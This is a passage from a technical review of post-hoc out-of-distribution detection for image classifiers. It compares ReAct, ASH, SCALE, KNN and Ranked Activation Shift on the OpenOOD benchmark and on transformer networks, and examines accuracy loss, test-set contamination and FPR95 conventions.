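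SCALE's detection can get worse while its accuracy stays the same, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. At p = 95, its FPR95 on near-OOD images was 78.62%, compared with 59.76% at p = 85 and 68.56% for plain energy.

ASH-S, by contrast, lost accuracy in every comparison by Xu and colleagues, and lost the most on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR networks are DenseNet-101s with 342 penultimate features. The detection results match those in the ASH paper, so the CIFAR pruning levels are presumably the same.

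| ID data | Pruning | Activations left | Unedited accuracy | Accuracy with ASH-S | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 17 of 342 | 94.53% | 94.02% | 0.51 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 34 of 342 | 75.04% | 71.65% | 3.39 points |
| ImageNet | 85% | 307 of 2,048 | 76.18% | 75.51% | 0.67 points |

The accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 is more than six times the loss on CIFAR-10, partly because the CIFAR-10 network makes so few mistakes to begin with. ASH-S increases the number of mistakes by 14% on CIFAR-100, 9% on CIFAR-10 and 3% on ImageNet.

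No experiment has isolated the cause. One possibility is that on CIFAR-100 the top class often has only a small lead and few activations survive the edit. A small lead makes the label easier to change, and a network with 75% accuracy presumably has more small leads than one with 95%. ImageNet should have plenty of them too, but its network keeps 307 activations, compared with 34 for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 network keeps even fewer, but has only ten classes to separate.

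The number of activations kept per class doesn't explain the pattern by itself. On ImageNet, about 0.3 are kept per class, slightly fewer than on CIFAR-100, but accuracy falls much less.

A different conjecture about these datasets, from *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), is that the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier has much less spare capacity than that of a CIFAR-100 or ImageNet classifier. If spare capacity in the last layer were the main protection against pruning, CIFAR-10 should lose the most accuracy with ASH-S, but it loses the least, even at a higher pruning level. The conjecture is therefore a poor explanation for the loss on CIFAR-100, although this result doesn't refute it, because it wasn't about ASH.

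Measuring accuracy at several pruning levels on both CIFAR networks would help, as would testing networks with the same classes but more features in the penultimate layer. If accuracy falls because few activations survive pruning, the wider networks should lose less accuracy at the same pruning percentage.

ASH-S loses accuracy on CIFAR-100 but greatly improves detection. Over the four OOD sets that Xu and colleagues used, average FPR95 fell from 81.34% with plain energy to 47.89% with ASH-S. SCALE reached 45.86% with no measured loss of accuracy, so the loss was avoidable on this network.

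### What a sweep on one network leaves uncertain

Every setting in these sweeps uses the same test images, which makes it possible to estimate which accuracy changes could be due to chance. If an edit changes whether the predicted label is right on m images, and is equally likely to fix or break each one, the net change in correct labels has a standard deviation of √m.

ReAct's gain of 20 images at the 99th percentile could easily be due to chance, since the standard deviation would be √400 = 20 if the edit changed the correctness of 400 labels. The loss of 665 at the 90th percentile is almost certainly not due to chance, because the standard deviation would be only about 224 even if the edit had changed the correctness of all 50,000 labels. The same is true of the loss of 339 images on CIFAR-100, where the largest possible standard deviation for 10,000 images is 100. The 35-image difference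 between ReAct and ASH-S in the comparison by Xu and colleagues is much too small to rank the two methods.

This calculation covers only variation from the choice of test images. Training the same architecture again from a different random starting point gives different features, which might tolerate clipping or pruning better or worse. The ReAct and ASH papers report no repeated training runs for their accuracy sweeps, so their results don't show how much the accuracy losses would vary between runs. The ASH paper's CIFAR results report a spread for DICE (an FPR95 of 49.72% ± 1.69 points on CIFAR-100) but none for the ASH variants. ASH-RAND also draws random numbers, but its table gives one accuracy per pruning level, with no spread across draws.

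Later work has only partly filled this gap. Guglielmo and Masana used three trained networks for each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the 200-class subset of ImageNet, but only one ResNet-50 for full ImageNet.

They also tested whether edits do more harm when ID images are degraded. On CIFAR-10 images with corruptions such as altered contrast, the edited networks had about the same average accuracy as the unedited one. This is weaker evidence that edits do little harm on CIFAR-100, because ASH-S loses much more accuracy on clean images there than on clean CIFAR-10 images, where the loss is small.

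Overall accuracy also doesn't show which classes lose the most. At 90% pruning, ASH-S loses 575 correct labels on ImageNet. These could be spread evenly, at about one for every two classes, or they could be more than half of the images in 20 classes, since each class has 50 validation images. Clipping and pruning hurt different kinds of class, so the losses are likely to be somewhat concentrated, but measuring this would require accuracy figures for each class.

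## Standard benchmarks on CIFAR and ImageNet

The experiments so far come mostly from papers that introduced a method, and each paper used its own networks, OOD sets and settings. OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark suite by Zhang and colleagues, keeps these the same for every method. Its main results cover 20 post-hoc detectors on the same trained classifiers, along with methods that change how the classifier is trained.

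### How OpenOOD v1.5 tests a detector

The suite has four ID datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200, which is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K.

| ID data | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet |
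| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Tiny ImageNet contains small photos from 200 ImageNet classes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) has 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked one by one. The near-OOD and far-OOD results are averages over datasets, so NINCO counts as much as SSB-hard even though it is about an eighth of the size.

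For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD sets into near and far by content. The near sets show objects, as CIFAR does, while the far sets contain digits, textures and scenes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also come from the same source collection, so their images look similar in style. ImageNet's classes are too varied to sort this way, so a set counts as near if existing detectors do poorly on it. This definition partly accounts for the gap between near and far results on ImageNet.

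Far sets, whose content differs more from the ID data, are not always easier to detect than near sets. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, softmax confidence has an AUROC of 77.76% on the far sets and 80.27% on the near sets.

Many detectors have a setting to choose, such as ReAct's percentile or KNN's k. Some earlier papers chose it on the test images, which makes the results look too good. Zhang and colleagues instead set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR test images and 5,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each method, they pick the setting that best separates these held-out images from the OOD tuning images, as measured by AUROC, and test it on the remaining images. The OOD tuning images still resemble some of the OOD test images, because Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O supply images for both. The automatic search is off by default, according to OpenOOD's documentation, so users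 who don't turn it on may get quite different results from the published ones.

For CIFAR and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and repeated the training three times. For ImageNet-1K, they used one pretrained ResNet-50 from PyTorch, so those results don't show how much performance varies across training runs.

### KNN leads on CIFAR-10 and ASH on ImageNet

The table gives the average AUROC on the near and far sets for the methods described earlier.

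| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.03% | 90.73% | 80.27% | 77.76% | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| Energy | 87.58% | 91.21% | 80.91% | 79.77% | 75.89% | 89.47% |
| ReAct | 87.11% | 90.42% | 80.77% | 80.39% | 77.38% | 93.67% |
| ASH | 75.27% | 78.49% | 78.20% | 80.58% | 78.17% | 95.74% |
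| ViM | 88.68% | 93.48% | 74.98% | 81.70% | 72.08% | 92.68% |
| KNN | 90.64% | 92.96% | 80.18% | 82.40% | 71.10% | 90.18% |

On CIFAR-10 near-OOD images, KNN beats ASH by 15.37 points. The standard deviations are 0.20 points for KNN and 1.04 for ASH, so variation between training runs can't explain the gap. On ImageNet-1K, ASH beats KNN by 7.07 points on the near-OOD sets and 5.56 on the far-OOD sets.

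Comparing both methods with energy, across all four ID datasets, shows that the reversal is gradual:

| ID data | ASH minus energy, near | ASH minus energy, far | KNN minus energy, near | KNN minus energy, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −12.31 | −12.72 | +3.06 | +1.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | −2.71 | +0.81 | −0.73 | +2.63 |
| ImageNet-200 | −0.12 | +3.04 | −0.93 | +2.30 |
| ImageNet-1K | +2.28 | +6.27 | −4.79 | +0.71 |

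ASH improves with each row down the table, while KNN gets worse on the near sets. The number of classes rises from 10 to 1,000 in the same order, but the images, the OOD sets and, in the last row, the network also change, so the benchmark can't separate their effects. A ResNet-18 alone doesn't make ASH fail, since ASH with that network has the best far-OOD result of all 20 post-hoc methods on ImageNet-200, at 93.90%.

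Guglielmo and Masana found that r tends to be larger for OOD images on CIFAR-10, which fits ASH's failure there. But r also tended to be larger for OOD images on ImageNet-200, where ASH does well, so this can only be part of the explanation.

For KNN, the number of classes is a plausible cause, though the benchmark doesn't test this directly. The features of ten distinct classes can form tight clusters with a lot of empty space between them, and an unfamiliar image that falls in that space is easy to detect. With 1,000 classes, many of them similar animals, the features of an unfamiliar animal are more likely to fall close to those of a familiar one.

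Results for the individual ImageNet sets show where KNN falls behind. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, report these AUROCs for a ResNet-50, with settings chosen from ID images alone:

| Method | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 73.18% | 81.69% | 94.88% | 91.72% | 91.33% |
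| ASH | 73.27% | 83.17% | 96.60% | 96.29% | 92.90% |
| KNN | 63.09% | 79.87% | 85.99% | 96.91% | 86.90% |

KNN is slightly ahead of ASH on Textures and behind on the other four datasets. This matches KNN's original ImageNet results, where its whole gain over energy came from Textures.

Detection methods have improved less on near-OOD images than on far-OOD images. On ImageNet-1K, ASH improves on softmax confidence by 10.51 points on the far sets but only 2.15 on the near sets, where both ViM and KNN do worse than softmax confidence. On CIFAR-100 near-OOD images, none of the 20 methods beats the maximum logit, which scores 81.05%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that near-OOD gains are smaller partly because researchers designed and tested their methods mainly on far-OOD sets.

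Small differences on ImageNet-1K don't establish a ranking. ASH's near-OOD AUROC is 0.79 points higher than ReAct's, but both were measured on only one network. On ImageNet-200, ReAct's near-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.98 points over three training runs.

Zhang and colleagues also timed the detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet images. ReAct added little running time, but some methods, including ASH and KNN, could be far slower. KNN has to search its stored features, but ASH only edits 2,048 numbers per image, so ASH's slowness may well come from the software.

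### The accuracy column doesn't measure the cost of editing

In the same results table, every post-hoc method has the same ID accuracy, which is 95.06% on CIFAR-10, 77.25% on CIFAR-100, 86.37% on ImageNet-200 and 76.18% on ImageNet-1K. The spread over three training runs is also the same for every method, at 0.30 points on CIFAR-10. KNN and ViM can't change a label, so this is expected for them. For ReAct and ASH, it indicates that Zhang and colleagues used the labels predicted before the activations were edited. Both methods would have lost some accuracy with the labels predicted after editing, as they did in the comparison by Xu and colleagues.

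The column is correct for a system that keeps the original labels. It doesn't show that ASH's edit leaves accuracy unchanged, because the experiment never used the labels predicted after the edit. Mondal and colleagues repeat these accuracies beside their own versions of ReAct and ASH, so their table has the same limitation.

The ImageNet-1K entry is also slightly higher than the 76.13% that PyTorch lists for its older ResNet-50 weights, probably because OpenOOD tests on 45,000 images instead of 50,000. The two figures are consistent if the network labels 75.68% of the other 5,000 images correctly, and chance could easily explain a difference that small.

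### Methods that change the training do move accuracy

Accuracy does vary among the training-time methods in the table, because each one produces a different classifier. LogitNorm trains the network on logits scaled to a fixed length. RotPred adds the task of predicting how an image has been rotated. G-ODIN changes the last layer, and MOS groups the classes and gives each group an extra "others" option.

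| Training method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far | ImageNet-1K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with softmax confidence | 88.03% | 90.73% | 95.06% | 76.02% | 85.23% | 76.18% |
| LogitNorm | 92.33% | 96.74% | 94.30% | 74.62% | 91.54% | 76.45% |
| RotPred | 92.68% | 96.62% | 95.35% | 76.52% | 90.00% | 76.55% |
| G-ODIN | 89.12% | 95.51% | 94.70% | 70.77% | 85.51% | 74.85% |
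| MOS | 71.45% | 76.41% | 94.83% | 72.85% | 82.75% | 72.81% |

On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm and RotPred detect OOD images better than any post-hoc method. LogitNorm lowers accuracy by 0.76 points, while RotPred raises it by 0.29 points, which is less than its variation across runs. On ImageNet-1K, no training-time method in the benchmark detects OOD images as well as ASH does on a normally trained network, and MOS lowers accuracy by 3.37 points.

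Most of the accuracy losses are below one percentage point, but some are much larger. CSI, a contrastive method, is 61.60% accurate on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.25% for ordinary training. UDG, which trains with additional OOD images, is 68.11% accurate on ImageNet-200, compared with 86.37%. The accuracy column is essential for these methods because anyone who uses the new detector also has to use the labels predicted by the retrained classifier.

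Training with OOD images can also inflate test results when those images resemble the test images. Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a set of OOD images, has a near-OOD AUROC of 88.30% on CIFAR-100, more than seven points above the best post-hoc method. The OOD images it trains on are similar to Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. On the far-OOD sets, its AUROC is 81.41%, lower than KNN's.

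The best near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K comes from combining ASH, a post-hoc edit, with AugMix, which trains the network on mixtures of altered copies of each image. AugMix raises ASH's AUROC from 78.17% to 82.16% on the near sets and from 95.74% to 96.05% on the far sets, and it raises the network's accuracy from 76.18% to 77.63%. It raises the near-OOD AUROC of softmax confidence by only 1.47 points. PixMix, another augmentation method, raises accuracy to 77.44% but lowers ASH's far-OOD AUROC to 92.17%, so the benefit depends on the kind of augmentation. These accuracies are measured without ASH's edit, so they don't include any loss it causes.

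### Why ASH looks strong on CIFAR in its own paper

ASH's poor results on CIFAR are surprising given the results in its own paper. In that paper, ASH-S detected OOD images far better than energy on a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-100. On OpenOOD's CIFAR-100 networks, ASH's AUROC is 2.71 points lower than energy's on the near-OOD sets and only 0.81 points higher on the far-OOD sets. The two evaluations use different networks, test sets and tuning methods.

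The test sets partly explain this. According to Zhang and colleagues, most OOD sets in earlier papers are far-OOD. They also excluded some common CIFAR test sets, such as a resized version of the LSUN scene photos, because visible artefacts make those images trivial to detect. But ASH also performs poorly on commonly used far-OOD sets. On CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues measured an AUROC for ASH of 76.28% on SVHN and 78.37% on Textures, compared with 92.48% and 92.97% for KNN.

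The choice of tuning images matters much less here. Mondal and colleagues tuned ASH in three ways that need no real OOD images. One uses random noise and another uses adversarial images. Their own method leaves some classes out of the training data, trains a new classifier on the rest, and treats the missing classes as OOD. Averaging their results over the near and far sets gives the following for CIFAR-10:

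| Tuning images | ASH, near | ASH, far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenOOD's set from Tiny ImageNet | 75.27% | 78.49% |
| Random noise | 75.44% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial images | 78.20% | 82.33% |
| Left-out training classes | 77.99% | 80.71% |

All four versions are roughly nine points or more below plain energy, so better tuning images wouldn't make ASH match it on these networks. The network is therefore the most likely main cause. Running ASH on both the DenseNet-101 and the ResNet-18, with the same OOD sets and the same range of pruning levels, would test this directly.

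ASH can do far worse still. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, tested 28 scores with a different software library, using CIFAR classifiers that they downloaded from OpenOOD. Most of their CIFAR-10 results are close to those of Zhang and colleagues, but not those for ASH:

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Zhang and colleagues, near | Zhang and colleagues, far | Novello and colleagues, near | Novello and colleagues, far |
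|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 87.58% | 91.21% | 87.80% | 89.75% |
| KNN | 90.64% | 92.96% | 90.75% | 92.66% |
| ReAct with energy | 87.11% | 90.42% | 86.97% | 88.48% |
| ASH with energy | 75.27% | 78.49% | 26.86% | 23.91% |

An AUROC of 26.86% means that a random OOD image scores as more familiar than a random ID image about 73% of the time. A simple sign error in the software is unlikely, because the same combination reached 87.53% on the far sets with ImageNet-200. SCALE also fell to about chance on CIFAR-10, at 51.03% on the near sets and 47.57% on the far sets. Both results fit the finding that r separates ID and OOD images in the wrong direction on CIFAR-10.

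Both studies used OpenOOD's classifiers, so the 48-point difference on the near sets presumably comes from ASH's variant or pruning level. A user who moves ASH from ImageNet to a small classifier without retuning it could therefore get a detector that tends to score unfamiliar images as more familiar than in-distribution ones. KNN and ReAct seem much less prone to this, at least on CIFAR-10.

### When the tuning images do matter

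ReAct was tuned on random noise in its original paper, and this works well on ImageNet. In results by Mondal and colleagues, noise-tuned ReAct has an average AUROC of 77.55% on the near sets and 93.58% on the far sets, almost the same as with OpenOOD's tuning images. But on CIFAR-100, noise tuning gives only 73.54% on the near sets, compared with 80.77% in OpenOOD.

The choice of tuning images hardly affects KNN on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet, tuning on noise lowers its near-OOD AUROC from 71.10% to 60.10% and its far-OOD AUROC from 90.18% to 78.87%. Most of the far-OOD drop comes from iNaturalist. Noise looks so unlike a photograph that it probably does little to help choose a k that separates unfamiliar plants from familiar ones.

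Tuning on held-out training classes is more reliable. It keeps the AUROCs of ReAct, ASH and KNN on ImageNet-1K within about one point of OpenOOD's results, and the ranking of KNN and ASH still reverses between the datasets. KNN leads ASH by 12.51 points on CIFAR-10 near-OOD images but trails it by 5.33 on ImageNet far-OOD images. OpenOOD's tuning images therefore seem to give these three methods little unfair advantage.

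The result is less reassuring for methods with more settings. VRA and PLF, two activation-editing rules with three and seven settings, lose 3.04 and 3.37 points on ImageNet far-OOD images when they are tuned on left-out classes instead of OpenOOD's images. Part of their advantage in OpenOOD's protocol may come from being tuned on images that resemble the test images.

The method also requires a lot of computation, even though it is supposed to avoid retraining. For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues tried five numbers of left-out classes with ten random selections each, which required training 50 additional classifiers. The final detector still works with the original network, but choosing its setting requires the full training data, so someone who has only downloaded a trained network couldn't use the method.

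### ImageNet objects in the OOD sets

Two of OpenOOD's five ImageNet test sets, SSB-hard and Textures, contain many images that aren't OOD. The audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images they examined. In Textures, the share is still 20.0% after removing four categories that overlap with ImageNet classes. The share is much lower in OpenImage-O, at 4.9%, and in iNaturalist.

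SSB-hard makes up half of the near-OOD average, so its flaws matter a great deal. Suppose a detector separated the truly OOD images perfectly, and the 41.6% with ImageNet objects scored like ordinary ID images. Its AUROC would be

0.584 × 100% + 0.416 × 50% = 79.2%

Even if this detector scored 100% on NINCO, its near-OOD average would be 89.6%. ReAct and ASH score about 73% on SSB-hard, already fairly close to this detector's 79.2%. The room for progress on near-OOD images may be smaller than it appears from the benchmark, and a method could exceed 79.2% by failing to recognise familiar objects.

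KNN's one strong result on ImageNet, an AUROC of 96.91% on Textures, seems to depend partly on errors that the benchmark counts as successes. If 20% of the Textures images contain ImageNet objects, KNN can reach that AUROC only if those images score below a random ID image at least about 85% of the time. Perhaps they score low because they are close-ups or show only part of the object. Under the definition that Bitterwolf and colleagues use, these low scores are mistakes.

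Contamination can also hide real differences between detectors. In tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues with a vision transformer, it hid part of the advantage of Mahalanobis distance over softmax confidence. When they removed the images with ImageNet objects from a 400-image sample of Places, FPR95 improved by 19.6% for softmax confidence and 26.3% for Mahalanobis distance. On Species, a set of plant, animal and fungus photos in which 57.0% of the images contained ImageNet objects, it improved by 25.6% and 33.2%.

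To fix this, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO from 64 classes, 35 of them from Species, and inspected every image themselves. They displayed a network's five most likely labels beside each image to help them remember all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They removed any image with even a partly visible ImageNet object and any unclear case. They were also strict about which classes qualified as OOD. Sumatran orangutans don't, for example, because ImageNet's class name includes the general word "orangutan", even though the class's scientific name refers only to the Bornean species.

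ASH leads KNN by 3.30 points on this cleaner set and by 10.18 on SSB-hard, so most of its near-OOD advantage on ImageNet comes from the more contaminated set. The reversal doesn't depend on contaminated images, because ASH also leads by 10.61 points on iNaturalist and 6.00 on OpenImage-O.

### Two meanings of FPR95

OpenOOD's FPR95 figures aren't directly comparable with those in the ReAct or ASH papers, because Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positive class. Their FPR95 is the share of ID images rejected, while the older convention uses the share of OOD images accepted.

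The two figures can differ greatly for the same detector. Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The AUROC is 91.0% under either convention.

| Convention | Threshold | Images counted as errors | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID images are positive | 1.36, which accepts 95% of ID images | OOD images above the threshold | 24.9% |
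| OOD images are positive | 3.29, which rejects 95% of OOD images | ID images below the threshold | 61.4% |

The OOD scores are more spread out in this example, so catching nearly all the OOD images requires a very high threshold. If the ID scores were more spread out instead, the second figure would be the lower of the two. Converting one figure into the other requires the full distributions of scores.

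OpenOOD's convention is also far more sensitive to contaminated test sets. The ideal detector from the earlier SSB-hard example is perfect except on images with ImageNet objects, which it scores like ordinary ID images. In the older convention, its FPR95 would be 0.95 × 41.6%, or 39.5%. In OpenOOD's convention, it would have to reject 95% of SSB-hard, which means all the truly OOD images and 88% of those with ImageNet objects. It would then also reject 88% of the ID images, so its FPR95 would be 88%.

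The older convention is closer to actual use when the user sets the threshold from ID images alone. The OpenOOD figure is relevant to someone who must catch nearly all OOD images and wants to know how many ID images would be wrongly rejected as a result. AUROC is safer for comparing OpenOOD's results with those of other papers, as long as the test sets are the same.

### The leaderboard since 2023

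The benchmark's rankings are somewhat out of date. The only dated announcement on the official leaderboard page, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), is from June 2023. Version 1.5 was still the latest release as of June 2026, according to GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, a copy of the project's documentation. The software now includes SCALE, AdaSCALE, VRA and other post-hoc methods that are missing from the main results table.

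SCALE would rank ahead of ASH on ImageNet. HyperAI's list of published results, *Out Of Distribution Detection On Far Ood*, gives SCALE a far-OOD AUROC of 96.53% with a ResNet-50, compared with 95.74% for ASH in OpenOOD. It also lists ISH, a training-time method from the SCALE paper, at 96.79%. SCALE has the usual accuracy of 76.18%, while ISH has 76.74% because it changes the network's weights.

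## Tests on other architectures and newer editing rules

The experiments behind ReAct, ASH and SCALE mostly used convolutional networks whose penultimate features are never negative. Djurisic and colleagues, for example, tested ASH on ImageNet only with a ResNet-50 and a MobileNetV2, both of this kind. Many newer classifiers, including most vision transformers, have penultimate features that can be negative. On these networks, ASH can do much worse than chance, and SCALE can do worse than the plain energy score.

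### The same rules on eight networks

Zhao and colleagues tested the editing rules on eight ImageNet networks. Two are convolutional, four are transformers (two ViTs and two Swins) and two are MLP-Mixers, which use fully connected layers in place of convolutions and attention. They used each rule with the setting from its original paper, so ASH-S always pruned 90% of the activations. The table gives the average AUROC over eight OOD sets. The last column shows results for a rule that Zhao and colleagues fitted to each network.

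| Network | Softmax confidence | Energy | ReAct | ASH-P | ASH-B | ASH-S | Fitted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.26% | 81.01% | 86.54% | 83.00% | 88.62% | 90.25% | 88.11% |
| MobileNetV2 | 77.41% | 82.83% | 85.37% | 83.84% | 88.28% | 88.24% | 86.36% |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.40% | 67.65% | 76.86% | 21.17% | 46.68% | 18.52% | 82.59% |
| ViT-L/16 | 78.40% | 70.11% | 81.07% | 20.27% | 38.95% | 18.61% | 83.23% |
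| Swin-S | 80.89% | 75.95% | 85.10% | 21.78% | 36.54% | 18.26% | 84.53% |
| Swin-B | 77.26% | 60.14% | 80.10% | 22.11% | 49.85% | 19.27% | 83.71% |
| Mixer-B | 80.31% | 78.42% | 77.18% | 35.85% | 21.73% | 33.91% | 78.46% |
| Mixer-L | 79.93% | 79.01% | 78.32% | 29.69% | 83.15% | 19.29% | 78.85% |

On the older four-set test, the AUROC of ASH-S falls from 95.12% on the ResNet-50 to 16.47% on ViT-B/16. A random OOD image then scores as more familiar than a random ID image about 84% of the time, so the score is still informative but reversed. At the usual threshold, the detector accepts 99.62% of the OOD images.

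Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 83.53%, compared with 74.31% for plain energy. But a user would need OOD images to find out that the score was backwards, and it isn't backwards on every model. ASH-B's AUROC is 21.73% on the smaller Mixer and 83.15% on the larger one.

ASH-S performs poorly on a ViT-B/16 even with better tuning. Guglielmo and Masana tuned each rule on held-out OOD images and measured an AUROC of 22.68% for ASH-S.

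ReAct does much better, improving on energy by 9 to 20 points on the four transformers, compared with 5.5 points on the ResNet-50. Its AUROC is still lower on the transformers than on the ResNet-50, mainly because energy does so poorly on them. On ViT-B/16, ReAct does worse than softmax confidence.

### What negative features do to ASH and SCALE

A ResNet-50 applies a ReLU shortly before its last layer, so its features can't be negative. A ViT or Swin instead applies layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of an image's features from each feature, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Before the scale and offset are applied, the features sum to zero, so some of them have to be negative.

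ASH-S has an AUROC of only 26.86% on ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with signed features, so attention isn't the cause of the poor detection. Guglielmo and Masana also list ten of the most accurate ImageNet networks, and only two of them have non-negative penultimate features.

SCALE and ASH-S multiply the features by exp(r), where r is the total activation Q divided by the sum Q_p of the largest activations. The next table shows how r changes when some features of a six-feature vector change sign, with Q_p as the sum of the two largest activations.

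| Features | Q | Q_p | r | Multiplier exp(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 3.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.3, 1.0) | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 4.48 |
| (0.2, −3.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.3, 1.0) | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.00 |
| (0.2, −3.0, 0.6, −0.9, 0.3, 1.0) | −1.8 | 1.6 | −1.125 | 0.32 |

The magnitudes are the same in every row, so the activation is equally concentrated, but the multiplier ranges from 4.48 to 0.32. Without the learned scale and offset, Q would be zero for every image and SCALE would have no effect. With them, r depends on what remains after positive and negative features cancel. Kim and colleagues found that on ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, r no longer separates ID from OOD images and can even be larger for OOD images.

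A multiplier below 1 can also change the predicted label. SCALE in effect divides each class's bias by the multiplier, so a multiplier of 0.32 makes the biases count about three times as much as in the original network. On a ReLU network, SCALE can only make the biases count less. Xu and colleagues found that SCALE left accuracy nearly unchanged on ReLU networks, but this is weak evidence about its effect on a transformer.

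Pruning fails for a separate reason, since ASH-P doesn't use r and still falls to about 21% on the transformers. ASH keeps the features with the highest values, so in the last two rows it would delete −3.0, the feature with the largest magnitude. A large negative feature raises the logit of any class with a negative weight on it, so deleting it can remove the main evidence for the right class.

This explains why ASH-P gets worse, but not why its scores reverse. They may reverse because OOD images have more extreme activations on both sides of zero, as Kim and colleagues observed in networks with signed features. Keeping only the highest values might then give OOD images higher scores.

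Signed features don't always cause a collapse. Zhao and colleagues measured an AUROC of 91.06% for ASH-S on a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which is worse than energy's 97.22% but well above chance. Kim and colleagues found that SCALE beats energy on DeiT3-B, another ImageNet transformer, by 80.49% to 77.71%.

### Fitting the edit to the network

Zhao and colleagues' own rule makes no assumption about the sign of the features. It divides the range of feature values into K = 100 equal intervals and gives each interval one multiplier. For a training image, let I_k be the part of the largest logit that comes from features in interval k. The multipliers are

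θ_k = √K · E[I_k] / ‖E[I]‖

where E[I] is the list of average contributions over the training images. The rule strengthens features in intervals that usually support the predicted class, and reverses the sign of features in intervals that usually count against it. It needs no OOD images. Its AUROC stays between 78% and 89% on all eight networks, although softmax confidence does better on the two Mixers.

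Zhao and colleagues also counted how often this edit changes the top class, which is more informative than a net change in accuracy. On 10,000 ImageNet training images, with the biases left out, it changed the class for 6.8% on the ResNet-50, 6.5% on MobileNetV2, 1.1% on ViT-B/16 and 0.4% on Mixer-L. They consider these shares small enough for their derivation, which assumes that the top class stays the same. But at the same rate, the edited ResNet-50 would label about 3,400 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images differently. The count doesn't measure how many of the new labels are wrong.

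### Ranked Activation Shift

Guglielmo and Masana's Ranked Activation Shift (RAS) replaces every activation with a value from a fixed profile. To build the profile, it sorts the features of each training image and averages the values at each rank across images. For a test image, each unit receives the profile value that matches its rank, so the unit with the lowest activation receives the lowest value. The last layer then computes logits from the new features, and the detector usually uses the energy score of those logits.

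With the profile (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.3, 2.0), the vector (0.2, 3.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.3, 1.0) becomes (0.1, 2.0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 1.3). Every image gets the same set of values, and only their arrangement across the units differs. RAS has no percentile to tune, and it can handle negative features because it uses only the order of the feature values.

The next table gives the AUROC averaged over OpenOOD's near and far sets, along with the accuracy of the original and edited labels. The first three rows use a ResNet-18 and the others use ImageNet networks.

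| Network or ID data | Energy | ReAct | SCALE | RAS | Original accuracy | Accuracy with RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.00% | 89.31% | 85.18% | 90.24% | 95.06% | 95.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.15% | 80.52% | 81.29% | 82.09% | 77.25% | 77.26% |
| ImageNet-200 | 87.51% | 88.13% | 90.29% | 89.51% | 86.37% | 86.16% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.03% | 87.15% | 90.42% | 86.55% | 76.17% | 76.04% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.76% | 84.27% | 59.05% | 83.78% | 77.80% | 77.73% |
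| ConvNeXt-T | 69.36% | 77.87% | 60.10% | 83.31% | 82.11% | 82.15% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 59.36% | 80.85% | 65.22% | 84.86% | 83.74% | 83.71% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.35% | 79.12% | 68.64% | 81.48% | 81.14% | 81.14% |

RAS is most useful on the last three networks, where it beats energy by 9 to 26 points. On the ResNet-50 it is nearly four points behind SCALE. RAS has the lowest FPR95 in seven of the eight settings but the highest AUROC in only five, so Guglielmo and Masana's statement that it outperforms every method they compared in all but one setting is true only of FPR95. With ViM on ImageNet, RAS lowered AUROC from 84.29% to 82.47%, although they write that it improves detection whichever score is used after it.

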